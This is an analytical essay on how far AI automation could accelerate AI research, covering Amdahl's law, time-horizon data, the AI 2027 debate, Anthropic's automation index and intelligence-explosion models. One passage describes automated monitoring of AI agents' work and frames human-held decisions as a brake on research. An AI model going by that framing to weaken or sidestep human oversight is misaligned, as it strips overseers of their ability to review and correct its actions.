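Filling the gap with a straight line on a logarithmic graph removes most of Amdahl's flat start, though the choice may look neutral. If the automated share f measures progress towards a milestone with speed s, the speed along the way is s^f, exactly what the formula for σ gives at σ = 1. Using this line therefore means assuming that tasks replace each other much more easily than in Amdahl's law, and more easily than in GATE or Jones's examples.

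The table shows three curves that all reach a speed of 25 at full automation.

| Automated share | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 2.8 | 5 |
| 75% | 3.6 | 6.3 | 11 |
| 90% | 7.4 | 13 | 18 |
| 100% | 25 | 25 | 25 |

At the halfway point, research is 2.6 times as fast under σ = 1 as under the strict law. Faster research also brings the next stage of automation sooner, so the dates can differ by more than the speeds suggest.

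How long the speedup curve stays flat depends on how quickly the automated share grows, as well as on σ. Davidson's model can pass through the flat part in a few years or in decades, depending on how much more compute the later tasks require. A high σ also doesn't guarantee a large early speedup. In Anthropic's scenario for today's AI, AI helps only partially with nearly every task, which brings the speedup back to about what the strict law gives. In GATE, the gain at 50% automation is halved in the setting where displaced workers leave.

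The models also measure different things, so their results are only roughly comparable. *Takeoff speeds report* gives the speed of AI research and development, GATE's figures here are for labour in the whole economy, and Jones's and Anthropic's are for research output per dollar. *AI 2027* and Forethought give the speed of software progress.

| Model | Inputs | From automation to speed | Speed when partly automated | Speed when fully automated | Main judgment |
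|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Spending on chips and research | Effective compute sets the automated share, which adds research labour | 1.3 at 20%, 1.8 at 40% | Depends on the chips available to run AI | How much more compute it takes to automate 100% than 20% |
| GATE | Compute for training and running AI | Combines tasks with σ = 0.61 | Up to 3 or 6 at 50% | Depends on the number of digital workers | Compute needed for full automation, and where displaced workers go |
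| Jones | Task share, productivity and cost of AI | Budget formula with σ = 0.5 | Up to 9 at 50% of human tasks | 2.25 times the gain in machine productivity | How strong the bottlenecks are in each field |
| Anthropic, computer science | Hours per task, suitability for AI, prices | Jones's approach | 1.96 with today's AI | 15–16 | How much of each task AI can do |
| *AI 2027* | Milestones and human time between them | Assigned multipliers | 5 for a superhuman coder | 25, then 250 | The multipliers |
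| Forethought | Speed at full automation | Assumed directly | Not derived | 8, with a range of 2 to 32 | The initial speed |

The task-based models are better for predicting when acceleration becomes visible, because readers can check their assumptions about the early curve. A reader who disagrees with σ = 0.5 can try another value. It is harder to tell what a multiplier of five for a superhuman coder implies about the remaining tasks. But a formula with several uncertain inputs is not necessarily more accurate than an expert's direct estimate, and the experts may know ways to save compute that the formula omits.

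Better data on tasks would help most. Jones points to PaperBench, a 2025 benchmark in which AI systems try to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers. Its creators split the work into 8,316 parts that they could grade separately, and the best AI system at the time succeeded on 21%. If each part had taken people equally long and AI did its share instantly, the strict law would give a speedup of 1.27 for that kind of work. Jones also suggests varying the effort that goes into each part and seeing how the final result changes, to estimate σ.

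Ho (2026), in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, proposes tracking the automation of AI research with a database like O\*NET, the US government's record of the tasks that make up each occupation. If the database included the hours people at AI laboratories spent on each task before AI, forecasters could put a measured automated share into these formulas. At present they mostly have to guess it from the effective compute of the latest models, from surveys or from the share of code that AI writes.

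## Will the last research tasks be automated slowly or all at once?

Even an exact figure for today's automated share would not show how the remaining human work will shrink. Suppose a laboratory has automated half of its research and works at twice its old pace. Here are three paths the other half could take:

- Steady shrinking: AI takes over half of the remaining human work every year.
- A stubborn residue: AI never learns to do work that took up 5% of the original hours, but takes over half of the rest every year.
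- A missing skill: work that took up 20% of the original hours depends on one skill that AI lacks, such as telling a promising result from a lucky one. AI takes over half of the rest every year and learns the skill in the fourth year.

The table gives the speedup on each path under the strict form of Amdahl's law, with unlimited AI labour.

| Years from now | Steady shrinking | Stubborn residue | Missing skill |
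|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 8 | 6.2 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 16 | 9.4 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 32 | 13 | 53 |
| 5 | 64 | 16 | 107 |

The laboratory that never automates the last 5% of its work can become at most 20 times as fast as it was before automation, because 1/0.05 is 20. Its pace rises by about 80% in the first year but only about 20% in the fifth.

A plateau in the speedup is weak evidence of a permanent limit, because the speedup levels off in the same way shortly before a large group of tasks is automated at once. The laboratory with the missing skill is the slowest of the three until the third year, and its speedup seems to be approaching a limit of five. Outsiders could easily conclude that AI can't do a fifth of its research, but a year later its speedup is nearly 13.

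The supply of AI labour would limit the jump. With ten times as much AI labour as human labour, the speedup would rise from 4.2 to 11.

A residue of unautomated tasks also limits research less if other work can partly make up for it. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, a 5% residue caps the speedup at 400 instead of 20. Even under Amdahl's law, which allows no substitution, the cap would be 40 if AI helped people do the residual tasks twice as fast.

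Real laboratories may face several bottlenecks, one after another, as Anthropic did when code review became its new bottleneck. Suppose a 100-hour project still needs 50 hours of human work, in five blocks of ten hours that each require a different skill. As AI learns these skills one by one, the speedup rises from 2 to 2.5, 3.3, 5 and 10, and learning the last skill removes the limit set by human work. If each skill takes longer to learn than the one before, years could pass between a speedup of 5 and one of 10, and during every wait the remaining human work would look permanent.

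### From time horizons to an automated share

Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time, to estimate how fast the human-only share shrinks. This also requires knowing how research hours divide between short and long tasks. If AI could do every task of up to eight hours, and those tasks took up 63% of research time, the automated share would be 63%.

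For this division, Tadepalli uses 96 tasks from METR's test suite that skilled professionals were timed completing. Half of the tasks took less than about 25 minutes, and three quarters took less than 80. But the 15 tasks longer than four hours accounted for 74% of the total time. An AI that could do only the other 81 would handle 84% of the tasks but 26% of the work. This distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few very long tasks make up much of the total.

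Tadepalli assumes that the tail follows a Pareto distribution, which makes the human-only share proportional to h^−k, where h is the time horizon and k measures how quickly the hours thin out as tasks get longer. Doubling h multiplies the human-only share by 2^−k, however long the horizon already is. The fitted k is 1.31, and 2^−1.31 is about 0.4, so each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human work.

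METR's time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. The next table starts with half the work automated and follows four doublings. The last two columns use the ends of Tadepalli's range for k.

| Days | Human-only share at k = 1.31 | Speedup at k = 1.31 | Speedup at k = 0.52 | Speedup at k = 1.87 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 131 | 20% | 5 | 2.9 | 7.3 |
| 262 | 8% | about 12 | 4.1 | 27 |
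| 393 | 3.2% | 31 | 5.9 | 98 |
| 524 | 1.3% | about 77 | 8.5 | about 360 |

This is the path of steady shrinking, but much faster than in the earlier example. With the central estimate, the maximum speedup rises from 2 to about 77 in less than 18 months. The speedup grows about 2.5-fold with every doubling, so there is no final burst, but institutions that need years to react would hardly notice the difference between this growth and a burst.

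The dates depend on which trend continues. Over the whole period from 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled every 196 days, and at that rate the four doublings would take about 26 months. Tadepalli attributes just over half of the horizon's growth to larger training runs. If laboratories stopped increasing their training compute, each doubling would take about 285 days, and all four would take more than three years.

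The index k is even less certain. Tadepalli gets 1.31 by fitting the curve to tasks longer than four hours. Including all tasks longer than one hour lowers it to 0.52. The high value of 1.87 comes from METR's trial with open-source developers. METR asked the developers for tasks of at most two hours, so long tasks are underrepresented in the data and the tail looks thinner than it is.

There is almost no evidence about very long tasks. The longest of the 96 tasks took 18.5 hours. METR's suite contains 31 tasks with an estimated length of eight hours or more, but people have completed only five of them under timed conditions. According to Anthropic, METR found that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, which is about the longest METR could measure without new tasks. Four more doublings would bring the horizon to 256 hours, or more than six working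 weeks, which is far longer than any measured task in the suite.

Steady shrinking also follows from the choice of a Pareto tail. If the total hours of work in tasks above a given length instead halved with every four hours added to that length, a horizon that grew from four to eight hours would automate half of the remaining work. Growing from 8 to 16 hours would automate three quarters of what was left, and growing from 16 to 32 hours would automate fifteen sixteenths. The last tasks would be automated at almost the same time, even if they shared no particular skill. Fifteen tasks are too few to tell with much confidence which tail shape is right.

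### Are longer tasks harder?

Tadepalli's conversion assumes that an AI system can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. Tadepalli supports this assumption with a model by the philosopher Toby Ord, in which an AI has the same chance of failing in each hour's worth of human work. Longer tasks are then harder only because they give the AI more chances to fail. In this model, an AI with a 16-hour horizon would complete about 80% of five-hour tasks and 99% of 14-minute ones.

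A laboratory would rarely hand over work that AI gets wrong half the time. But METR found that the length of tasks AI can complete with 80% reliability doubles as quickly as the length it can complete with 50% reliability. Requiring 80% reliability would therefore delay automation without slowing it once it began.

The more serious problem is that a task's length doesn't reliably predict how hard it is for AI. An experienced researcher may need only ten minutes to decide whether to abandon a training run, but that decision draws on years of watching such runs fail. Translating a large program into another language may take a person a month, yet the task suits AI well because tests show whether each part works. If short, hard tasks take up 5% of research time, the share left to people will shrink steadily and then stall near 5%, because the ability to do longer tasks won't help AI with these.

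METR's suite contains few tasks of this kind. Its tasks have automatic scoring, a clear scope and little outside context. METR checks each task for 16 features that make real work messy. The average task has 3.2 of these features, and none has more than eight. The horizon trend may therefore be of little use for predicting progress on other work, even if it is an excellent guide to tidy engineering work.

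### The dispute over AI 2027

Steve Newman, a software engineer who writes about AI, argued in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* that messy work would hold research back. The AI 2027 scenario's forecasters had estimated that people without AI assistance or extra compute would take well over a century to build superintelligence. They fitted this work into a few years by assuming that AI would make research 25, 250 and eventually 2,000 times as fast. Newman objected that such speedups require AI to accelerate nearly every detail of the work.

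According to Newman, the forecast reduced research to designing, running and analysing experiments. Laboratories also collect and clean data, design evaluations, manage training runs, test for safety and try out new models informally. Newman expected the list to grow, because training models for fields such as law or business might require experts in each.

Newman illustrated the point with 200 activities that each take up at least 0.1% of the work. Suppose AI is far better than people at 150 of them, moderately better at 40 and hardly any better at the last ten. Those ten take up at least 1% of the work, so research can go at most 100 times as fast. For research to go 2,000 times as fast, no more than 0.05% of the work could stay at its old speed, which is at most half of any one activity.

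*AI 2027* answered a simpler version of this objection. It argued that even if carrying out experiments took half of researchers' time and AI did not speed it up at all, AI could still more than double the pace of progress by choosing much better experiments. Newman replied that this treats progress as the product of two factors, and that other bottlenecks, such as a shortage of good training data, may have no such remedy. Newman also expected AI to learn to carry out experiments long before it learned to choose them well.

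Greenblatt replied by interpreting each milestone in *AI 2027* as describing the AI's weakest relevant skill. Under this interpretation, AI reaches a milestone only when no essential task still needs a person. Newman's ten activities would then delay the milestone, but they could not slow research once AI had reached it.

Greenblatt also pointed out that AI may be fast at a task without being better at it. If AI did the last ten activities only as well as people but 30 times as fast, the limit would rise from 100 to 3,000. Newman answered that speed does not help if the AI is incompetent. A large number of fast agents may be worth very little if they choose experiments badly, and people would still have to make those choices.

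Greenblatt's third argument used pure mathematics, which needs hardly any compute. Greenblatt expected mathematics to go more than 1,000 times as fast, however varied the work, if we could make a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians and run them all at 1,000 times human speed. By this reasoning, anyone who doubts the large multipliers for AI research needs to identify something the copies could not supply, such as compute. The example is convincing about variety, because the copies can already do everything mathematicians do. But it assumes full automation, so it does not show how long AI would take to reach it. Trammell's objection about coordination also applies to the assumption that a billion copies would find enough separate things to do.

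Newman accepted much of this in *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*. The follow-up withdraws the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone. But it adds that the milestones might take longer to reach, since an AI that can do everything a laboratory needs is close to one that can do everything, and people would have to build most of it without its help.

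Greenblatt's definition settles the dispute over arithmetic by counting the last tasks toward the waiting time instead of the speedup. *AI 2027* puts the step from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher at 3.4 years of unassisted human work. If the multiplier rises from 5 to 25 along the way, the step takes about four months. *AI 2027* also gives a guess of two to 15 years of human work if the methods that worked for coding do not carry over. Fifteen years of human work would take about a year and a half with the same rise in the multiplier, or three years if unautomated tasks held the multiplier at 5 until the end.

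The remaining disagreement is about whether messy tasks will be automated soon after coding. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, expects they will. Programming tasks that take months are themselves vague, and their intermediate steps are hard to check, so AI that masters them must already have learned to work without constant feedback. Lifland also expects an AI that can pursue long projects in varied situations to apply that ability elsewhere. Greenblatt expects full automation to arrive at about the same time everywhere except in vision and physical work. Both forecasts resemble the path with a missing skill.

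Newman is less sure, because AI systems have done far better on benchmarks than in ordinary work, and nobody knows how many obstacles separate the two. Lifland replied that similar doubts would have made past forecasts worse. Over three years, Lifland's median date for artificial general intelligence had moved from around 2060 to about 2031. This history is a good reason not to assume delay by default, but most of the unexpected progress came on the kind of task that benchmarks measure.

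### What Anthropic's index measures

Newman suggested a way to tell who was right. If AI gave at least a modest speedup on a steadily widening range of research tasks, the objection would be weaker. If it gave large speedups on a fixed set of tasks, and people had to supervise as much as before, the forecast was too optimistic. Nobody had a full list of the tasks to check this against. Ho has since drawn up a first version from existing literature and brainstorming. It has more than 60 tasks in six categories, each scored from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it.

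Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) includes an index of how much of the company's AI research and development its own models do. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and separate Claude models assigned the ratings.

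The ratings follow a scale from Epoch AI that resembles the levels of self-driving cars. It runs from no AI involvement through assistance and collaboration to work that AI leads, where a person gives a general instruction and supervises. At the top is work that AI does without any human involvement. For August 2026, the index gives:

| Level of automation | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development |
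|---|---|
| AI does the work alone | None |
| AI leads | About 26% |
| AI at least collaborates | More than 90% |

In February, Claude led less than 1% of the work.

By Newman's standard, these figures are evidence against a large residue, because AI contributes substantially to nearly all the tasks, and people now supervise the work rather than direct it on a growing share of them. But a person is still involved in all of the work, so there is no evidence yet of how the last human contributions will disappear.

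The rise from 1% to 26% in six months may also exaggerate how suddenly the work changed. If many tasks were just below the line between collaboration and AI leadership in February, a small improvement could have moved them all across it. The ratings are also open to doubt because Claude models judged Claude's contribution and may misjudge it in similar ways.

The index doesn't give a single automated share, f, because f is zero if we count only work that AI does alone and 0.26 if we count everything AI leads. Assigning each level its own task speedup works better. Suppose people get through AI-led work ten times as fast as before, collaborative work twice as fast, and the rest at the same speed. If these three kinds of work took up 26%, 64% and 10% of the old working time, the overall speedup is 2.2.

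But Tadepalli reports that Anthropic weights each category by the staff time spent on it, and the tasks date from July 2026. If the weights reflect current working time, the same task speedups give an overall speedup of 4.0, because the work that AI now leads must have taken up much more of people's time before. This figure is too high if much of that work is new.

The index also gives a rough check on the conversion from time horizons. On Tadepalli's fitted curve, an AI with a 16-hour horizon can do all but about 12% of the work in METR's suite, which would allow about an eightfold speedup. Anthropic had such a model well before August, when its AI led only 26% of the work and did none of it alone. A lab's real work is evidently much harder to hand over to AI than the test tasks are.

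Tadepalli uses the curve only for the rate at which human work shrinks, but that rate doesn't fit well either. If we count AI-led work as automated, the remaining work shrank by about a quarter in six months. Tadepalli's central estimate implies that it would shrink by about 70% in that time, and the lowest value of k implies about 40%. Part of the gap may come from weighting tasks by the time spent on them today, which gives too little weight to tasks that have become fast. Staff may also need time to learn what they can delegate. Still, the comparison supports the lower end of Tadepalli's range, where four more doublings give a speedup of 8.5.

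By METR's assessment, the pace of Anthropic's AI development about doubled in a year. The share of work that AI leads has changed much more.

### Which tasks may be left

Anthropic has not published the ratings for individual categories, so outsiders cannot see which tasks are furthest from automation.

If AI mainly lacks good judgment about research, that one weakness could keep several stages from being automated. In the hypothetical 100-hour project from the beginning, choosing ideas, analysing results and deciding what to do next took 35 hours. A laboratory that had automated everything else would have a speedup of 2.9. If AI then learned to judge research well, the laboratory could automate all 35 hours within a short time.

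Lifland treats research taste as one general skill, which would make this outcome more likely. But the experiment that Chan and colleagues cite, in which AI sometimes predicted better than experts which of two ideas would work, suggests that taste has separable parts. An AI may be good at ranking ideas people give it but bad at thinking of new ones or noticing that its own result is wrong. If so, AI would acquire these skills one after another, and the speedup would rise in several smaller steps.

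Some human work may remain for other reasons. One commenter on Newman's post listed physical jobs in data centres, such as replacing broken chips, laying cables and tracing faults that interrupt a training run. These jobs can delay research even though they are not part of it. A laboratory may also keep people in charge of some decisions that AI could make. If those decisions used to take up 5% of research time, the laboratory's speedup would stay below 20 under the strict law for as long as it kept people in charge of them.

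Such a rule holds research back more as everything else gets faster. Laboratories already automate much of their supervision. According to IT之家, Anthropic's monitoring system flags about 100,000 records of agents' work for review every week and passes about 50 of the most urgent to people. At ten minutes per record, reviewing everything flagged would take more than 400 full-time staff, while reviewing only those 50 would take one person about eight hours a week.

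## Must the feedback loop start abruptly?

If AI takes over a laboratory's last human tasks all at once, research speeds up abruptly. Amdahl's law does not imply that the feedback loop, in which better AI does more of the research that improves it, also starts abruptly. The law gives the speed of research at each automated share of the work, but it doesn't cover what raises that share or how much harder the next improvement will be to find.

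Three events are easy to confuse:

- Research becomes faster. AI progress runs at several times the pace it would have without AI.
- The speedup keeps growing. AI progress gets further and further ahead of that unassisted pace.
- Growth sustains itself. With staff and hardware fixed, each doubling of AI technology takes less time than the one before.

Suppose a laboratory automates 90% of its research and then makes no further progress on automation. Under the strict law, it continues to work ten times as fast as it would without AI. But because its speedup is no longer growing and researchers find the easy improvements first, each doubling of its technology takes longer than the last.

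The term "intelligence explosion" can refer to more than one of these events. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) defines it by size, as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Tadepalli defines a software intelligence explosion as growth that sustains itself with staff and compute fixed. A huge speedup that later fades meets only the first definition. Growth that accelerates by a few per cent a year could meet Tadepalli's definition long before outsiders noticed it.

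### The simplest loop

As on the path described earlier, let the human-only share shrink as A^−μ, where A is the level of AI technology. Under the strict law, a fixed staff of L researchers with more AI labour than they can use produces this much research:

R = L/(1 − f) = L × A^μ

A second equation describes how research improves the technology:

growth rate of A = δ × R/A^β

Here δ is a constant and β measures diminishing returns. The larger β is, the faster improvements get harder to find. Combining the equations gives:

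growth rate of A = δ × L × A^(μ−β)

Because δ and L are fixed, growth accelerates if μ is larger than β and slows if μ is smaller. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(μ−β).

With μ = 1 and β = 0.8, the growth rate rises by about 15% per doubling, since 2^0.2 is about 1.15. With β = 1.2, it falls by about 13%. Both loops in the table start with no automation, and their first doubling is set to take a year.

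| Doublings so far | Automated share | Research output | Months to next doubling, β = 0.8 | Months to next doubling, β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 1 | 50% | 2 | 10.4 | 13.8 |
| 2 | 75% | 4 | 9.1 | 15.8 |
| 3 | 88% | 8 | 7.9 | 18.2 |
| 4 | 94% | 16 | 6.9 | 20.9 |
| 5 | 97% | 32 | 6.0 | 24.0 |

Neither loop starts abruptly. With β = 0.8, the laboratory goes from no automation to 97% in just under four years, and its growth rate only doubles in that time. Growth accelerates from the first task that AI takes over, and there is no threshold at 90% or 99%. Research output still doubles on the steep part of Amdahl's curve, as automation rises from 94% to 97%, but diminishing returns offset most of the gain.

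With β = 1.2, they more than offset it. The sixth doubling takes two years, twice as long as the first, although the same staff would need about 93 years for it without AI. Progress can therefore slow down even while AI makes research more than 40 times as fast and the speedup is still growing.

The loop with β = 0.8 eventually becomes abrupt. After about seven years and 18 doublings, each further doubling takes less than a month, and people would be doing less than a hundred-thousandth of the original work. The formula gives infinite technology within another eight months, though physical limits would prevent that.

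Fairly small changes in the assumptions can turn a fading loop into an accelerating one, or the reverse. If tasks can partly replace each other, the exponent μ becomes μ/(1 − σ). At σ = 0.5 the exponent doubles, and the growth rate in the loop with β = 1.2 then rises by 74% per doubling instead of falling. Duplicated work has the opposite effect. If progress depends on research output to the power 0.7, the growth rate in the loop with β = 0.8 falls by 7% per doubling instead of rising. Fixed compute for experiments could also make that loop fade. With Redwood Research's exponent of 0.55 for labour, its growth rate would fall by 16% per doubling.

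### Essential tasks as a brake

Many economists expect the tasks that remain unautomated to hold growth back. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), argue that growth may depend less on what we do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". They build on the economist Baumol's observation that sectors where productivity grows quickly, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while the share of slower sectors rises.

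In one example from Aghion and colleagues, machines take over a constant fraction of the economy's remaining tasks every year, and tasks are poor substitutes for each other. The economy gets ever closer to full automation without reaching it, and output grows at a steady exponential rate. Even when machines do nearly everything, only about a third of all income goes to their owners. The rest goes to workers, because the few tasks they still do are essential and have become expensive compared with everything else. Aghion and colleagues find that the same forces can prevent explosive growth when AI automates research.

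The loop with β = 0.8 assumes that better AI causes more automation, whereas this example assumes that automation rises on a fixed schedule.

The earlier laboratory halves its human-only share, and so doubles its research output, every three years, however good its AI is. If β is 0.8, its technology eventually settles into doubling every 2.4 years. The speedup grows without limit, but the technology never grows faster than that, and its growth would start to slow if automation stopped.

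Real automation probably depends on both. AI cannot take over a task before it is good enough, but a laboratory also has to collect data, reorganise its work and learn which results to trust. The more these steps limit automation, the more the laboratory resembles the example from Aghion and colleagues.

The speed of automation also matters in *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (2026), by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek. As Tadepalli describes it, their model treats AI as one sector of an economy in which progress in one sector can help research in others. An explosion in their model could depend on feedback that a model of a single laboratory leaves out.

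In *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones makes a milder claim about weak links than in the 2019 chapter he co-wrote with Aghion and Benjamin Jones. He thinks automating intelligence could well raise US growth, which has averaged about 2% a year for 150 years, but that weak links would probably slow the acceleration.

### Starting from full automation

In their analysis for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson assume that AI already does all of the research, which removes the weak links. They then ask whether progress keeps accelerating with hardware fixed. The answer depends on r, the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If r is above one, growth sustains itself.

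Their toy example starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, AI runs twice as efficiently, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress fizzles out. If those later doublings take 3 and 4.5 papers instead, the three doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and progress would become infinite after eight months. At the threshold between these outcomes, each doubling needs exactly twice as many papers as the last.

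Either way, full automation could cause a jump in the pace of progress. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that the efficiency of AI software was doubling about every six months. They guessed that the doubling time might fall to a month or two once a company could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. The table shows what would happen next if the first doubling took a month.

| Doubling | r = 0.7 | r = 3 |
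|---|---|---|
| First | 30 days | 30 days |
| Second | 41 days | 19 days |
| Third | 55 days | 12 days |
| Fourth | 74 days | 7.6 days |
| Fifth | 100 days | 4.8 days |

With r = 0.7, software improves about 30-fold in less than a year before progress slows. This would be an abrupt start without a software intelligence explosion. Eth and Davidson start from full automation to keep the problem simple, but they expect progress to speed up considerably before then.

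Evidence on r comes from comparing past improvements in algorithms with growth in the number of researchers. Epoch AI's central estimates range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems, with 1.4 for image recognition. From this and other evidence, Eth and Davidson put r for AI software at roughly 1 to 4. They lower this to between 0.5 and 2 for fixed hardware, because past researchers had more and more compute for experiments, and each increase may also have opened up a new set of easy improvements.

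Training each new model takes time, which could also slow the loop. Eth and Davidson expect this to delay an explosion but not prevent one, because a laboratory can use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training. If algorithms became 30 times as efficient, the laboratory could train a model ten times as large in a third of the time.

*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) cites human population growth as an earlier case of self-sustaining acceleration. The population was about 200 million around 1 CE, and the next five doublings took about 1,100, 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. More people could farm more land, and they also found better ways to farm. The acceleration took many centuries to become obvious. It eventually ended, and the acceleration of AI progress would also end near a physical limit.

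Davidson and colleagues apply the same test to hardware. The table gives their rough estimates of the chance that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself if people don't hold it back. The delays come from Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025).

| Loop | Chance of sustained acceleration | Main delay |
|---|---|---|
| AI improves AI software | about 50% | About three months to train a leading model |
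| AI designs better chips | about 65% | Many months to bring new designs into factories |
| AI and robots make more chips | about 80% | Years to build factories |

The loops most likely to accelerate are also the slowest to respond. When several loops run together, Davidson and colleagues add the loops' values of r, which raises the chance of acceleration to about 75% for software and chip design, and to about 90% for all three loops. A software loop that falls slightly short of sustaining itself could therefore still be part of a larger loop that accelerates after a more gradual start.

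### Tadepalli's two conditions

The simplest loop assumed that the laboratory always has enough AI labour. In Tadepalli's model, that labour has to come from a fixed stock of chips, so it grows only as AI gets more efficient. Efficiency here means how much research a unit of compute produces on tasks that AI can already do, and it grows as A^η. With duplication λ, an explosion requires both of these conditions:

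- The human-only share shrinks fast enough: λμ > (1 − σ)β.
- AI efficiency grows fast enough: λη > β.

Without duplication or substitution, the condition on the human-only share is μ > β, as in the simplest loop.

If only efficiency improves, the remaining human tasks cap the speedup, and diminishing returns eventually slow progress. If only the automated share grows, the laboratory's workforce of people and AI systems stays fixed and cannot keep up as improvements get harder to find.

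A has no natural unit, so nobody can measure μ, η or β separately. Tadepalli therefore restates each condition as a return that must exceed one. The efficiency return is the number of times AI efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year while staff at leading laboratories grow about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the logarithms of these growth factors is 1.07.

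The automation return is the number of times the ceiling set by human work doubles when cumulative research doubles. Tadepalli estimates it at 3.45 from the growth of time horizons, counting only the growth due to better software. Doubling cumulative research would then raise the ceiling about 11-fold but make AI only about 2.1 times as efficient.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, each with different values for the uncertain inputs:

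| | Automation | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimate of return | 3.45 | 1.07 |
| 95% interval | 0.60–8.22 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Simulations with a return above one | 85% | 56% |

Both returns exceed one in 49% of the simulations, which therefore end in an explosion. In another 37%, only efficiency advances too slowly. In 7%, only automation does, and in the last 7%, both do.

The 49% is the share of simulations that explode when the inputs come from ranges chosen to span the published evidence. Other reasonable ranges would give a different share, so Tadepalli warns against reading it as the probability of an explosion. None of the simulations explode in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth, compared with 85% in the fifth with the fastest. The data are also noisy and describe past AI development.

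The estimates of efficiency growth differ widely. One, based on the falling price of running AI at a fixed level of performance, is 3.2-fold a year, while another, which counts only innovations that help equally at every scale, is about 9% a year. Tadepalli averages four estimates, with half the weight on the price data. Using only the price data would raise the efficiency return from 1.07 to 1.36. Tadepalli also considers the alternative of counting compute for experiments as a research input, which would lower the return to 0.80.

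The automation return looks safer, but it depends on substitution and on how quickly longer time horizons reduce human work. With no substitution between tasks, Tadepalli's central inputs give a return of 1.35 instead of 3.45. The lowest value of k, which fits Anthropic's automation index better, gives 1.38 with substitution and 0.54 without it. Under the strict law, automation could be too slow for an explosion even if AI efficiency grew quickly.

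An explosion near the central estimates would also be very gradual. In the long run, the smaller return determines how much growth accelerates. With a return of 1.07, each doubling of cumulative research raises the growth rate by only about 5%. Doubling the growth rate would take about 14 such doublings, during which AI would become roughly 40,000 times as efficient.

The model leaves out factors that could change the answer in either direction. It doesn't include the compute needed for experiments, and a shortage of compute could slow or stop the loop. It also can't describe a laboratory after full automation. If AI became much better than people at choosing research directions, the model would count this only as higher efficiency on that task, whereas *AI 2027* forecasts that it will be a main source of acceleration.

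### When the start would be abrupt

Tadepalli's automated share grows smoothly with the technology. Suppose instead that AI does 80% of a laboratory's research and lacks a single skill it needs to do the rest. How much the speedup jumps when AI learns that skill depends on how much AI labour the laboratory has by then and how well it could use that labour beforehand. The table compares speedups just before and just after the jump.

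| AI labour, as a multiple of human labour | Strict law | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | from 5 to 11 | from 9.6 to 11 |
| 100 | from 5 to 101 | from 22 to 101 |

The jump is largest under the strict law with plenty of AI labour, because most of that labour is idle until AI learns the skill. With σ = 0.5, the laboratory already gets some benefit from that labour before then, so learning the skill adds less speed.

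The longer AI takes to learn the skill, the larger the jump, provided AI efficiency keeps improving. At Tadepalli's rate of 2.5-fold a year, AI labour would grow from ten to 100 times human labour in about two and a half years. Once AI does all the research, growth sustains itself only if the efficiency return is above one.

Even this jump would take time. Training a leading model takes about three months, although developers can add some skills much faster by fine-tuning existing models. A fixed supply of compute for experiments would also reduce the jump's effect on progress. By Redwood Research's rule, raising the speedup from 5 to 101 makes software progress about five times as fast, rather than 20 times.

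Forethought expects the move from human-driven to AI-driven progress to take anywhere from months to decades, and to be most sudden in software, where research has less varied tasks than chip-making, more data to learn from and no physical work. Forethought measures the change by comparing the effect of 1% more AI systems on progress with the effect of 1% more people. The change begins when the AI effect is a tenth as large as the human effect and ends when it is nine tenths as large.

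Suppose a laboratory has ten times as much AI labour as human labour. At σ = 0.5, Forethought's transition runs from 50% to 75% automation. Under the strict law, extra AI systems add nothing until 91% automation, when the whole transition happens at once. By then research has already sped up 11-fold, so a sudden transition by this measure can follow a long and visible acceleration.

A laboratory could estimate how much its research speed could jump by measuring how much AI labour it could run but has no use for. Anthropic, whose agents already wait for people most of the time, would also need to know how many of the tasks that still require human attention depend on the same skill that the agents lack.

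## How much is AI speeding up AI research now?

In early 2025, METR found that people can be badly wrong about how much AI speeds up their own work. In a trial with 16 open-source developers, it randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. Otherwise, the developers could have saved AI for the tasks that suited it best, making it look more useful than it was.

AI made these developers about 20% slower on average, though they believed it had made them about 20% faster. METR (2026) puts their average error at 40 percentage points. In Amdahl's law, this slowdown is a task speedup of about 0.83. A laboratory where half of the work slowed down this much would run at 0.91 times its old speed.

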